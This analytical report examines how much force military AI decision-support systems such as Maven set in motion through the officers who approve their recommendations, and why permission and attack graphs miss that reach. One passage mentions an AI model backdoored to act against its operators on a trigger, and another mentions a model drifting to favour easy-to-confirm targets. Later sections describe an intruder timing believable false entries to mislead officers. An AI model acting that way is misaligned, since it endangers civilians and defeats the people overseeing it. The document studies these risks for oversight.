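# Measuring the indirect command reach of AI decision-support systems through the people who act on their recommendations

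## What does it mean for an AI system to have reach through people?

A decision-support system, or DSS, is software that analyses data and presents assessments, ranked targets or courses of action for a person to accept or reject. Such software dates from the 1970s, when it consisted largely of hand-built decision trees (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Saying "AI"*). Developers now train much of it on data instead, and the current debate about military AI is about these newer versions. A DSS does not fire weapons itself. The people who read its output give the orders, so the amount of force one system can set in motion depends on how they act on that output.

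In a hypothetical artillery headquarters, a decision-support system compares drone video, radar tracks and intercepted radio traffic. Its network account only lets it add entries to a queue of recommended targets, so it cannot send a fire order, move a gun or message a crew. One officer reads the queue. She commands four batteries, each with several guns, and when she picks an entry and gives the order, one or more batteries fire. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) lists artillery target selection and the pairing of weapons with targets among the jobs that governments and vendors propose for these systems.

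The officer is a *recipient*, meaning an officer, operator or analyst who receives a system's output and has authority to act on it or pass it on. The system's *direct reach* is the units, weapons and systems it can task with its own permissions, which here include no guns. Its *indirect reach* is the further actions that happen because recipients act on its output and would not have happened otherwise.

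The last clause of that definition excludes actions the person would have taken anyway. Suppose that one night the queue shows ten targets and the officer fires on eight of them. Her own forward observers had already reported five of the eight, and she would have fired on those five without the queue. The system's indirect reach that night was three fire missions. Counting all eight would overstate it, and "four batteries" is only an upper limit on what the officer could do with a recommendation if she chose to. Holding fire also counts if she would have fired on the target had the queue not ranked it last.

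"Indirect reach" is a working term with no standard definition. The closest idea in the policy literature is a distinction that Blanchard and Bruun (2025) draw in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something intervenes. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only if a human accepts the information as true and acts on it. This distinction explains how an error can lead to harm but not how often it does, which is the quantity at issue here. Indirect reach also includes correct recommendations, since an officer who acts on a recommendation extends the system's reach whether the strike hits a real enemy gun or a farmhouse.

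The term borrows from several older ideas, the most familiar of which is human control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) states in a submission to the United Nations that the humans who use a system must comply with the law, and that computer outputs should support human decisions and never replace them. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) defines meaningful human involvement as a sustained ability to understand, allow, challenge or override what a system produces. Both concern what the person is able or obliged to do. An officer may be fully able to override the queue but never do so during a whole campaign. Human control in this sense is then intact, but the system's indirect reach may still be large.

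Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior and a subordinate face a set of projects that look alike until someone investigates. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the superior learns this, she picks the project she likes best. Otherwise she approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because she might pick something worse herself. The subordinate's proposal thus determines the outcome in a share (1 − *E*)*e* of cases, although he has no right to decide. If the artillery officer has time to look properly into one queue entry in five (*E* = 0.2), and the system always has an entry to offer (*e* = 1), that share is 80 per cent. Overload and urgency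 both raise it because they leave the superior less time to investigate.

The model applies only in part. In it, an uninformed superior would do nothing without a proposal, so the subordinate causes every project the superior approves, whereas an artillery officer with an empty queue would still fire at something. More seriously, approving unread proposals makes sense in the model because the two parties' interests overlap to some degree, which Aghion and Tirole take as given. An intruder who controls the queue removes that overlap, and the officer has no reason to notice that her habit of approving unread proposals no longer makes sense.

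### Receiving, agreeing and acting because of

When an entry appears in the queue, the officer may receive it, agree with it, or act because of it, and these are easy to confuse. She receives it if it appears on her screen. She agrees with it if she thinks the target is a good one or orders the strike the entry proposes. She acts because of it if she orders something she would not have ordered without it. Only acting because of the entry is influence, and the logs don't record that directly. They may record that she opened an entry at 02:14 and gave a matching order at 02:16, but not what she would have done at 02:16 without the entry.

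A colleague in the next headquarters fires on only four of his ten recommendations, but he would not have found any of those four himself. The system's reach is therefore four missions through him and three through her. Ranking the two by approvals would reverse that order, because his approval rate is half hers.

Researchers who study civilian use of AI have met the same difficulty. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experimental papers and distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, an observable behaviour. A person may distrust a system and have to rely on it anyway, so a questionnaire about trust does not measure how much the officer depends on her queue. They add that even behaviour can mislead, because a match between the person's decision and the machine's advice does not show how the advice affected the person. *Do Students Rely on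 AI?* (2025), a field study of student conversations with ChatGPT, describes the usual remedy. Experimenters record what people decide before they see the advice, so that they can distinguish reliance from agreement that was already there. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists measures that use this first answer, including the share of people who switch to the machine's answer. The section on measurement considers how well these measures suit military decisions.

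A system can also influence people who reject its advice. Suppose the officer rejects the first entry in the queue and fires on the third. A record of accepted and rejected recommendations would count this as evidence of her independent judgment, but she may have considered the third target only because the queue listed it. Annett and Giordano place this effect at the level they call advisory AI, where the person keeps primary authority but the framing of the options shapes perception before deliberation starts. In their policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways go further and argue that these systems structure the choice before the human enters it. Neither text measures the effect, but the reasoning is sound, and it means that frequent rejections do not by themselves prove that a system's reach is small.

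### Who needs the figure

Security staff need to know a system's reach through people when something goes wrong. If an intruder takes over an account, the staff first work out how much damage is possible, ordinarily starting from what the account has permission to touch. For the recommendation queue, that method lists no weapons (a later section explains why maps of permissions and of attack steps give this result). Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe several ways that answer could be badly wrong. An adversary might corrupt the model's training data, feed it spoofed sensor readings during operations, or tamper with it so that it behaves normally in testing but acts against its operators when a particular trigger appears. A system may also drift from its operators' purpose with no adversary involved, for instance by learning to favour low-value targets because they are easy to confirm. According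 to the memo, researchers have seen such failures in experimental settings, and in military use the failures could affect decisions on the use of force while a human remains formally in control. To estimate how much damage was possible on a given night, security staff would have to know how many of the corrupted entries the officer was likely to follow.

Commanders need the figure earlier, when they decide how many cells (the small staffs that plan and direct fires) may share one system. If six cells share a DSS, one wrong entry can reach six officers within a minute, whereas a fault in a system used by one cell misleads only that cell. Sharing adds little risk and is probably sensible if the officers catch nearly every bad entry. If they catch few, the shared system becomes a single point of failure for six people who each believe they are deciding independently.

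No commander will want a system's indirect reach to be zero, however. Blanchard and Bruun note that militaries buy these systems to make human decisions better, faster and more consistent, and a queue that never changed what anyone did would be a waste of money. A good DSS has a large indirect reach when it works, but a large reach also makes a bad DSS dangerous, so the number alone is not enough to tell a good system from a bad one.

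Researchers who study loss of control, meaning the prospect that people cease to govern what AI systems bring about, have a more theoretical interest in indirect reach. Much of their literature concerns people who can no longer constrain an AI system, and the queue would not qualify because it never exceeds its permissions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that people can lose it without any AI gaining it. By that definition, the artillery officer loses control of the result when she means to silence the enemy's guns but a faulty queue directs her shells onto empty barns, even though she gives every order herself and the system has no goals of its own. The paper also treats control as a matter of degree, relative to who holds it and at what level, and indirect reach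 would measure one part of its loss.

### Two biases and two starting assumptions

How often an officer follows bad advice depends partly on two opposing tendencies. One is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that it can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. It leads to two kinds of mistake, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, using terms that later work still uses. A *commission error* happens when someone follows wrong automated advice without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. For example, the officer fires on an entry in the queue although her own drone feed shows a school bus. An *omission error* happens when someone misses a problem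 because the system gave no alert, as when the officer never looks for an enemy battery because it never appears in the queue.

*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is correct or more accurate than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion*, which describes forecasters who choose a human's prediction over a more accurate statistical one. In the artillery headquarters, an averse officer would ignore a correct entry and wait for an observer to confirm it by telephone while the target drives away. Aversion reduces a system's indirect reach. This is a loss when the system is sound, but if the system is corrupted, aversion may be the only thing that keeps the guns from firing on the targets in its queue. The same officer can defer too readily on one type of target and be too averse on another, and an average over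 all her decisions could then look like good judgement.

Much of the argument about military DSS assumes an answer to these questions, for example that human approval reduces the system's reach to nothing. Approval does that only if the officer with the four batteries would have given the same orders without the queue, which no diagram of the system can establish. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), a design for the Brazilian armed forces, sends every recommendation that could affect operations or weapons through a mandatory approval gate to preserve meaningful human control. It also calls for each recommendation to come with a justification that the person at the gate can trace to its sources. The gate stops whatever that person refuses, but it only settles who has the right to decide, and the officer already had that right.

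The opposite assumption, that approval is a formality and the system in effect commands the batteries, fails as a general rule. It doesn't account for the officer who checks recommendations, or the one who dislikes the machine and overrules it when it is right, so it would set the system's reach at eight missions on a night when the true figure was three. Blanchard and Bruun raise the worry behind this assumption cautiously, writing that automation bias can lead to a situation in which the human passively approves recommendations. Rosen and Anderson-Samways more bluntly call the belief that these systems preserve human judgment flawed, and they may be right about many headquarters.

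For the queue and the four batteries, the system's reach is zero under one assumption and everything the officer approves under the other. Where it falls between the two will depend on her workload, the other information she has, and her past experience of the system, so each case needs its own evidence. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the United States Military Academy with the general public, describes behavioural research on automation bias in military settings as limited, even as armed forces adopt decision-support systems to speed up their targeting.

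## How do AI recommendations become orders in armed forces today?

The artillery officer with the queue decides alone, but in a larger headquarters several people handle each entry before anyone fires, and any of them can stop it. How much they can check depends on how much the software has determined before the entry reaches them.

Procedures differ between forces, and a strike planned weeks ahead leaves more time for review than one on a vehicle that has just appeared. Still, Rosen and Anderson-Samways present a hypothetical case that broadly matches public descriptions of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, built by Palantir. In this case, a drone films a lorry under some trees beside a farm.

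### From a lorry under the trees to a fire order

The drone's video enters the system along with satellite images, radar tracks and intercepted calls. A detection model, which is software trained on labelled images, marks the lorry as a probable rocket launcher. An analyst can check that detection against the video, but she has no practical way to review the hours of footage in which the model marked nothing, so a launcher it missed will probably stay missed. False detections can also be common. In her book *Project Maven*, the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson writes that the first Maven models had an accuracy below 30 per cent in new terrain, and at times below 10 per cent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). If accuracy here means the share of detections that were right, analysts in those early years had to reject most of the detections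 they saw, and analysts using a better model get less practice at rejecting false ones.

The system then ranks the lorry against other possible targets. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways' example, each entry on the list comes with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians. The analyst can reject an entry or move it up, but she did not choose what is on the list. An article in War on the Rocks calls this a "triage trap".

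At the validation step, an analyst decides whether the lorry is a launcher. She can ask for a look from a second sensor or check for reports of rockets coming from that area. Other evidence helps only if it is independent. If the software itself matched an intercepted call to the lorry, the analyst may think she has two sources, but the match could be as wrong as the label. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* describes a mistake of this sort at sea. An AI system with access to signals intelligence and open-source data led analysts to believe that a Chinese commercial ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran, and the US military nearly boarded it. No boarding took place, so a mistake can get past the analysts without becoming an order.

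The analyst now asks for strike options. The system pairs the available aircraft and guns with munitions and estimates the collateral damage of each pairing, which is the expected harm to civilians and their property. Staff can check whether the map of the farm is current and whether people live there. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways' example, the target gets ready to move, so the analyst limits the options to weapons already in the area, and the new option has a larger blast radius. The officers must then weigh the chance of escape against the added risk to civilians. But the estimate relies on the identification of the target, so it counts the family in the farmhouse as civilians at risk and the men in the lorry as an enemy crew. If the lorry is in fact carrying hay, the men are civilians too, and the estimate omits them even though they are the most likely to die.

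A military lawyer then reviews the proposed strike. Under British targeting doctrine, as War on the Rocks describes it, a legal adviser considers whether the force could strike in compliance with international law, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. Either adviser can object, or ask for a fresh image or a smaller weapon. But both normally start from the file that the earlier steps produced. If that file wrongly reports a rocket launcher beside an empty barn, the lawyer can correctly find that the strike it describes would be lawful, even though there is no launcher.

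Newsmax describes a Pentagon demonstration in which Maven turned an observed threat into a targeting workflow, weighed the available assets and gave a commander a set of options. A commander can reject them all, wait or send the file back, and may have information that the software lacks, such as the address of a go-between in ceasefire talks. If the commander approves an option, the order goes to an aircraft or an artillery battery. A pilot may still see the target and call off the attack, but a gun crew several miles away receives coordinates and has almost nothing to check.

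Staff used to carry detections through these steps by hand. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a video that the work once took eight or nine systems (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, CNN). Each transfer took time, and probably also gave somebody a reason to look at the detection again. In the single system, an analyst, a lawyer and a commander have all approved the strike on the lorry, but only the analyst examined whether it was a launcher. Counting approvals would therefore overstate how many times that question was checked.

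### Maven in the war with Iran

Project Maven began in 2017 as an experiment to help analysts search drone footage. In March 2026, weeks into the war with Iran, the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System a "program of record", which gives it long-term status and is meant to secure its funding. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. "Supported" could mean anything from nominating the target to showing it on a map.

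The figures for what the system processes come only from Manson's reporting, which GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) summarises. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Newsmax. The figures for strikes come from other sources, including Michael Kurilla, a retired general who oversaw the 2025 bombing of Iran, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington.

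| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| More than 179 | Data feeds into Maven | Manson alone, in GZERO Media |
| About 1,000 a day | Targets the system could process before it included language models | Manson alone, in GZERO Media |
| 5,000 a day | Targets it could process with language models, including Anthropic's Claude | Manson alone, in GZERO Media |
| Over 1,000 in 24 hours | Targets that US Central Command's system allowed it to attack | Kurilla, in Lyngaas |
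| Over 1,000 | Targets struck in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war | Media reports, in Newsmax |
| 300 to 500 a day | Targets struck per day after three weeks | CSIS, in Newsmax |

Maven can process 5,000 targets a day and US forces strike 300 to 500, but these figures don't show that people reject at least nine in ten. The 5,000 is the system's capacity, and it may process fewer on a given day. The same target may also come up repeatedly, and a force may leave a good target alone because it has no aircraft free.

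The War on the Rocks article similarly divides 24 hours by a thousand strikes and gets roughly 86 seconds per targeting decision. This is the average interval between strikes, which would equal the time per decision only if one team handled every strike in turn. Twenty teams working in parallel would have had nearly half an hour for each decision, and planners probably chose many of the first day's targets well before the war.

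None of these accounts gives the number of staff. Lyngaas's summary of Kurilla's remarks suggests that more staff were needed, because more data meant more people to review and approve potential targets and to carry out the missions. If a careful review of one target took five minutes, a single stage of review for 5,000 targets a day would take about 417 hours of work, or 52 people on eight-hour shifts. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage, which would multiply the number of people needed.

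Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came round to it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets came up on his screen, with little insight into why the system had flagged them. This is the closest public description of how an officer works through the queue, but it is one reporter's retelling of one man's experience. It is also unclear what his click did. Accepting a potential target may only have passed it to others for validation, well before any order to fire. An attentive targeter would also have clicked "accept" nearly every time if nearly all the entries were good.

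### Gospel and Lavender

In Israel's war in Gaza, the military's Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups. Yuval Abraham described Lavender in April 2024 in *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew site *Local Call*, after interviewing six Israeli intelligence officers. One officer who approved targets reported spending about 20 seconds on each and adding nothing beyond a stamp of approval. According to Abraham, officers mainly checked that the marked person was a man, although they knew that Lavender was wrong in about one case in ten.

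The Israeli military disputed this. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, denied using AI to identify militants, and said analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal definitions. Human Rights Watch (2026) has separately documented Israel's use of automated digital tools in Gaza, some of which use AI, but the claim about how long officers spent on each name rests largely on Abraham's interviews.

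The two accounts are partly compatible, since a directive can require an independent examination that an officer with dozens of names to review doesn't carry out. Even if accurate, the 20-second figure covers only one check by some officers in one period of the war. It excludes finding the person and choosing the weapon, and it comes without a count of how many names the officers rejected. The content of the check may matter more than its length. An officer who confirms only that the target is male will catch cases where the system marked a woman, but will approve almost every man it marked by mistake.

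### Minab, Somalia and Barisha

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. At least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12, according to the UN and Iranian officials cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images shows that the school was inside the compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016.

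AI's role is alleged but not confirmed. Some Democrats in Congress have asked whether it was partly at fault. Lyngaas reported in the spring that this was not yet clear and that the Pentagon was investigating. Mehr News Agency's *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran* reports that one US senator saw no reason to believe AI had any role in the targeting but wanted to know for a fact. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reports that Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials in September about possibly faulty AI-assisted operations.

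The wall suggests a simpler cause, an old record that still listed the school building as part of the base. Planners might have chosen the building from the same record without any AI. If investigators found that Maven had displayed or ranked the school as a target, they would know that the error passed through the system, but they would still have to establish whether the school would have been on the list without it.

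*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026), written for the monitoring group Airwars, covers many US strikes in Somalia, whereas Minab was a single strike. It examines strikes before and after December 2017, when, according to Manson, Maven arrived at an air base in the country. In the two years before, Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths. In the two years after, it recorded 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths, as Bot Mutiny reports.

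Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. The minimum toll was about 0.39 deaths per strike before Maven and 0.52 after. Had it stayed at 0.39, the 153 strikes after Maven would have killed about 60 people, so 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the increase in strikes and 19 to the higher toll per strike. Maven could have contributed to both, since its purpose included finding more targets and speeding up the process.

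Any of several changes in how strikes were approved and carried out could also have raised both the number of strikes and the toll of each, even with no computer involved. In early 2017 the Trump administration declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. According to The Nation's *Death From Above*, commanders could then attack anyone they deemed a member of the armed group Al Shabab, whereas previously the person also had to pose a threat to the United States. Strikes also needed less vetting by other agencies. Bot Mutiny lists two further changes from Shabibi's reporting: officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

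In early 2020, Airwars' minimum death count for the whole period since 2007 was 71, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020). The 2026 study reports at least 104 deaths in four of those years, presumably because Airwars has since added or reclassified incidents. The US military's own count in 2020 was two.

Shabibi concludes only that he found no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, which is a fair answer to advocates who claim it did. The figures cannot establish that Maven caused the rise, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. A before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of everything else that changed at the time. Even a perfect estimate of the effect of Maven's arrival would combine the effect of its recommendations with that of faster communications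 and better maps.

One incident in the same study comes closer to showing the effect of a single output. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha, most US surveillance was focused on his compound. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men. A third, Barakat, lost an arm. He says they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

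The observers had missed the vehicle, so the strike probably would not have happened without the detection, which would make it a full case of indirect reach. Some doubt remains because the account of Maven's role comes from Manson's book, and an observer might have noticed the vehicle a minute later. One known case also can't show how often detections lead to strikes, since nobody has published the detections that commanders ignored in the same period.

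### What Directive 3000.09 covers

Lyngaas reports that Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told a Senate committee in 2026 that "humans make decisions" and that AI "is not making lethal decisions". A Pentagon official added that the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of an AI tool. Both statements may be accurate, but they establish only who makes the decision and who is responsible for it.

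The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it last updated in 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive does not cover decision-support systems, so it applies to a drone that picks its own target but not to a system that ranks thousands of targets for people to approve.

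Some rules still apply to decision support. The law of armed conflict requires commanders to limit civilian casualties as far as feasible, whatever technology they use, and the Pentagon's 2020 guidelines call for appropriate judgment in the use of AI generally. But neither sets a minimum time for review or requires a check on how often people reject the system's recommendations. In November 2026, states were deciding whether to begin negotiating an international treaty on autonomous weapons. According to Bot Mutiny, the proposed treaty would not cover target identification systems such as Maven, because the UN definition includes only systems that both select and strike a target.

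The Pentagon had not revised the directive by May 2026. On 19 May Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told a Senate subcommittee that it "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. His examples were mine-seeking vehicles and a space-based interceptor. The directive already covers both in principle, so an update along those lines could leave its treatment of decision support unchanged. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would go further and direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, out of concern about how AI might generate target lists, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

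### The missing numbers

Congress has heard more than once that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Witnesses gave this warning in Washington on 16 September at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The witnesses came from human rights organisations, research institutes and a university, and none represented the Pentagon, which holds the records that could confirm or refute the warning. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) were still setting out what legislators should ask defence officials about AI in targeting, in *Questions for Congress*.

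An estimate of Maven's reach would need to start with rejection rates, the share of nominations that people turn down at each step. The Pentagon would have to provide separate rates for nominations that later proved wrong and for the rest, because an overall rate of 10 per cent could mean that reviewers catch every bad target or that they discard good ones at random. Experiments on military personnel measure rejection rates under test conditions, but the rates can differ in a headquarters at war.

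The next input is time per decision, measured from when a reviewer opens an entry to when they approve it. An average would hide how much these times vary. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on one target and five seconds on each of the next twenty, the mean is about 33 seconds, although no single review took close to that time.

The number of independent reviewers may be the hardest to establish. Suppose an analyst, a lawyer and a commander would each catch half of all wrong targets when working alone. If they judge independently, one wrong target in eight gets through. If the lawyer and the commander approve whatever the analyst has approved, half get through, even though all three still sign the file. An organisation chart does not show this *reviewer dependence*, the degree to which a second reviewer becomes more likely to approve because the first one did.

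The software that carries a target from detection to order could routinely log most of what people do with an entry, including when they opened it, what they looked at and whether they rejected it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend logs that auditors can use. The Pentagon rarely discloses even which strikes involved AI, so outside researchers cannot count the cases a rejection rate would apply to.

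## Why do permission graphs and attack graphs leave this reach out?

Security staff usually trace the reach of a compromised account with one of two graphs. A *permission graph* shows which accounts have technical permission to do what to which resources. An *attack graph* shows the steps by which an intruder could gain further access in a network, given its weaknesses and connections. Both are good at finding unintended access in networks too large to check by hand. However, neither would show any guns within reach of the artillery officer's queue.

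### The permission graph

A permission graph has a node for each account, group, machine, file or other resource. A link runs from an account to a resource if the account may, for example, read it, write to it or send it orders. Links can also run from an account to a group, because members have whatever access the group has, or from one account to another, because an administrator who can reset a colleague's password can take over the colleague's account. The analyst then runs a reachability query, which finds all the resources that can be reached from a given account by following the links in their direction.

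In the artillery headquarters, the nodes are the system's account, the queue, the officer's account and the four batteries. The system's account links to the queue because the system may add entries. The officer's account links to the queue because she may read it, and to each of the four batteries because she may order them to fire. A query from the system's account reaches only the queue, which has no outgoing links, while a query from the officer's account reaches all four batteries.

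The officer's read link points from her to the queue because she has permission to read it, although information flows from the queue to her. If an analyst reversed every read link and ran the query again, the system would reach the officer and, through her, the guns. But people in a headquarters can read much of what their colleagues write, so the reversed graph would also connect the weather report to the guns. It would list everyone the system could conceivably influence, which gives only an upper limit on its reach. For the queue, that limit is all four batteries.

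### The attack graph

Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel developed MulVAL, a widely used program for building attack graphs, at Princeton University (*MulVAL*, 2005). Tayouri, Baum and colleagues counted 938 academic publications that mention it (*A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage*, 2022). *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) applies it beyond ordinary office networks, to systems that run machine-learning models. Govindavajhala and Appel also studied Windows permissions in *Windows Access Control Demystified* (2006).

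MulVAL starts from a list of facts. A scanner on each machine reports which programs are running and which known weaknesses they have. Firewall settings show which machines can connect to which others. The administrator adds a list of who holds which account and a policy that states who may access which data, and how.

The program then applies rules to these facts. One rule concludes that an attacker can run code on a machine if five conditions hold:

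- A program on the machine has a known weakness.
- An attacker can exploit the weakness remotely to gain privileges.
- The program is a network service that runs with certain privileges.
- The attacker can connect to that service.
- The attacker is malicious, which in practice means someone from a part of the network where malicious users may exist.

The conclusion is a new fact, which may satisfy a condition of another rule. For example, an attacker who can run code on a web server can connect to any machine that accepts connections from that server.

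*Extending Attack Graphs to Represent Cyber-Attacks in Communication Protocols* (Stan, Bitton and colleagues, 2019) formally defines the resulting graph. It contains primitive facts (the inputs), derived facts (the privileges gained) and derivation nodes (each representing one use of a rule). A derivation node requires all the facts that lead into it, but a derived fact requires only one of the derivations that lead into it, because an attacker needs only one way to gain a privilege. The analyst names a goal, such as running code on the database server. MulVAL tries to prove that the attacker can achieve it, and the record of the proof becomes the graph.

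The analyst might enter these facts for the artillery headquarters. An intruder can run code on the decision-support server. The system's account has permission to write to the queue. The officer's account has permission to read the queue and send fire orders, and the batteries accept orders only from her workstation. The intruder's goal is to send a fire order to the first battery.

MulVAL can prove that the intruder can write to the queue, because whoever runs code under an account has that account's access. The next step would need a rule that leads from writing to the queue towards sending fire orders, and MulVAL's standard rules don't include one. Under one of the standard rules, an intruder who can alter a person's files gains that person's privileges, but that rule covers altered programs that the person later runs, and the queue contains only text and coordinates. MulVAL would therefore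 report that the intruder cannot reach the goal.

Suppose the software that displays the queue has a flaw that lets a malformed entry run code on the officer's workstation. MulVAL would find this attack, because the intruder could take over her workstation and send fire orders in her name. It would still miss a well-formed entry with false coordinates, even though the same guns might fire at the same farmhouse in both cases.

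### Why the proof has no next step

MulVAL derives all the access that anyone could obtain, then reports a violation wherever the policy does not allow that access. The false entry leads the officer to order fire, which the policy allows, so MulVAL does not report the order as a violation.

Ou and colleagues describe a real case that shows how much the method depends on who counts as an attacker. They ran MulVAL on part of a network with 700 users and found four weaknesses on the workstations. An outsider could exploit one of them, which was in a software library. Only someone who already had access to the machine could exploit the other three, which were in the core of the operating system. The administrators patched the library and could leave the other three unpatched, since only trusted users had access. That was sensible for an office network, where the danger from a user is that she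 might attack it. In the artillery headquarters, the danger comes from the officer being honest and in good standing, because the gun crews obey her.

Other graph models have the same problem. *Graph Models for Cybersecurity* (Wachter, 2023) reviews 70 of them and divides the agents they represent into attackers, who try to make the state of the system worse, and defenders, who try to maintain or improve it. Neither category describes an officer who shells a farmhouse because of a false entry, since she makes things worse while trying to defend.

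Even if the analyst added a link from the queue to the guns, the graph would show only that the link exists. It would look the same for an officer who follows one false entry in a hundred as for one who follows nine in ten. This simplification matters less for software, because an exploit that works on one machine will often work on another running the same version of the program. But two officers with the same training and the same screen may treat the same entry differently.

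What the entry says also matters. MulVAL's rules describe general types of attack, such as remotely exploiting a network service, and the standard rules don't represent whether a message is believable. The officer might readily believe an entry that puts a rocket launcher in a wood from which her observers reported rockets yesterday, but hesitate over one that puts it in a hospital car park. The intruder needs the same write permission for both entries, so the graph doesn't distinguish between them. He also chooses which one to write, and if he can see which entries she approves, he can learn what she finds convincing.

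Finally, attack graphs usually assume that an attacker who gains access never loses it. Ou and colleagues adopt this *monotonicity assumption* because gaining one privilege does not normally make it harder to gain the next. Once MulVAL derives a fact, the fact stays true for the rest of the analysis, and the order of the attacks makes no difference. Without the assumption, the computation can grow exponentially with the size of the network, whereas MulVAL's reasoning engine, which uses it, took about 16 seconds for a simulated network of 2,000 machines.

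An officer can lose trust in the queue. If she fires on an entry and her drone then shows a burning barn, she may check the next twenty entries by hand or stop using the queue. The order of entries also matters, since an intruder will probably do better by letting fifty good entries through before inserting a false one than by starting with the false one. Some older attack graphs could represent this, because each node describes the state of the whole network at one moment, which could include the officer's trust. But these graphs quickly become enormous. Stan and colleagues cite an early example with only five machines and eight exploits, which took two hours to build and had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 links.

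### The people these models do include

Attack graphs can include human actions. In one example from the MulVAL paper, an intruder breaks into a web server, moves from there to a file server, and alters programs that the workstations load from it. He gains control of a workstation only when an innocent user runs one of those programs. Ou and colleagues write that the user "might" do so, but their rule treats it as certain.

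A fuller version of MulVAL's rules lets the administrator label users as "incompetent", meaning careless about security. If a browser or mail program has a remotely exploitable weakness and a careless user has an account on the machine, MulVAL infers that an attacker can run code there with the user's privileges. This rule covers people who open malicious web pages and attachments. Under another rule, an attacker can obtain any careless user's password, with no further conditions. Both rules deliberately describe the worst case, and the administrator has to judge whether the attack is realistic.

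*An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool* (Sommestad and Sandström, 2015) compared MulVAL's predictions with the results of real attacks. Two teams, one from the Swedish Defence Research Agency and one from the Swedish armed forces, spent 48 hours attacking 199 target machines in eight fictitious organisations. MulVAL had predicted that an attacker could take full control of 80 of the machines but not of the other 119.

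| MulVAL's prediction | Machines | Machines the teams took over | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control possible | 80 | 6 | 8 per cent |
| Full control impossible | 119 | 34 | 29 per cent |

The teams were therefore more than three times as likely to take over a machine that MulVAL had ruled out as one it had listed as open to attack. The errors came mainly from the data and from how MulVAL interpreted them. The vulnerability scanner had missed the weaknesses that the teams used on all 34 of the ruled-out machines they took over, and MulVAL treated a remote exploit as giving an attacker only an ordinary user's privileges. When Sommestad and Sandström corrected both problems, MulVAL predicted all 40 successful attacks. The 74 machines that MulVAL listed but the teams did not take over are harder to interpret, because two days of failed attempts do not prove that a machine is safe.

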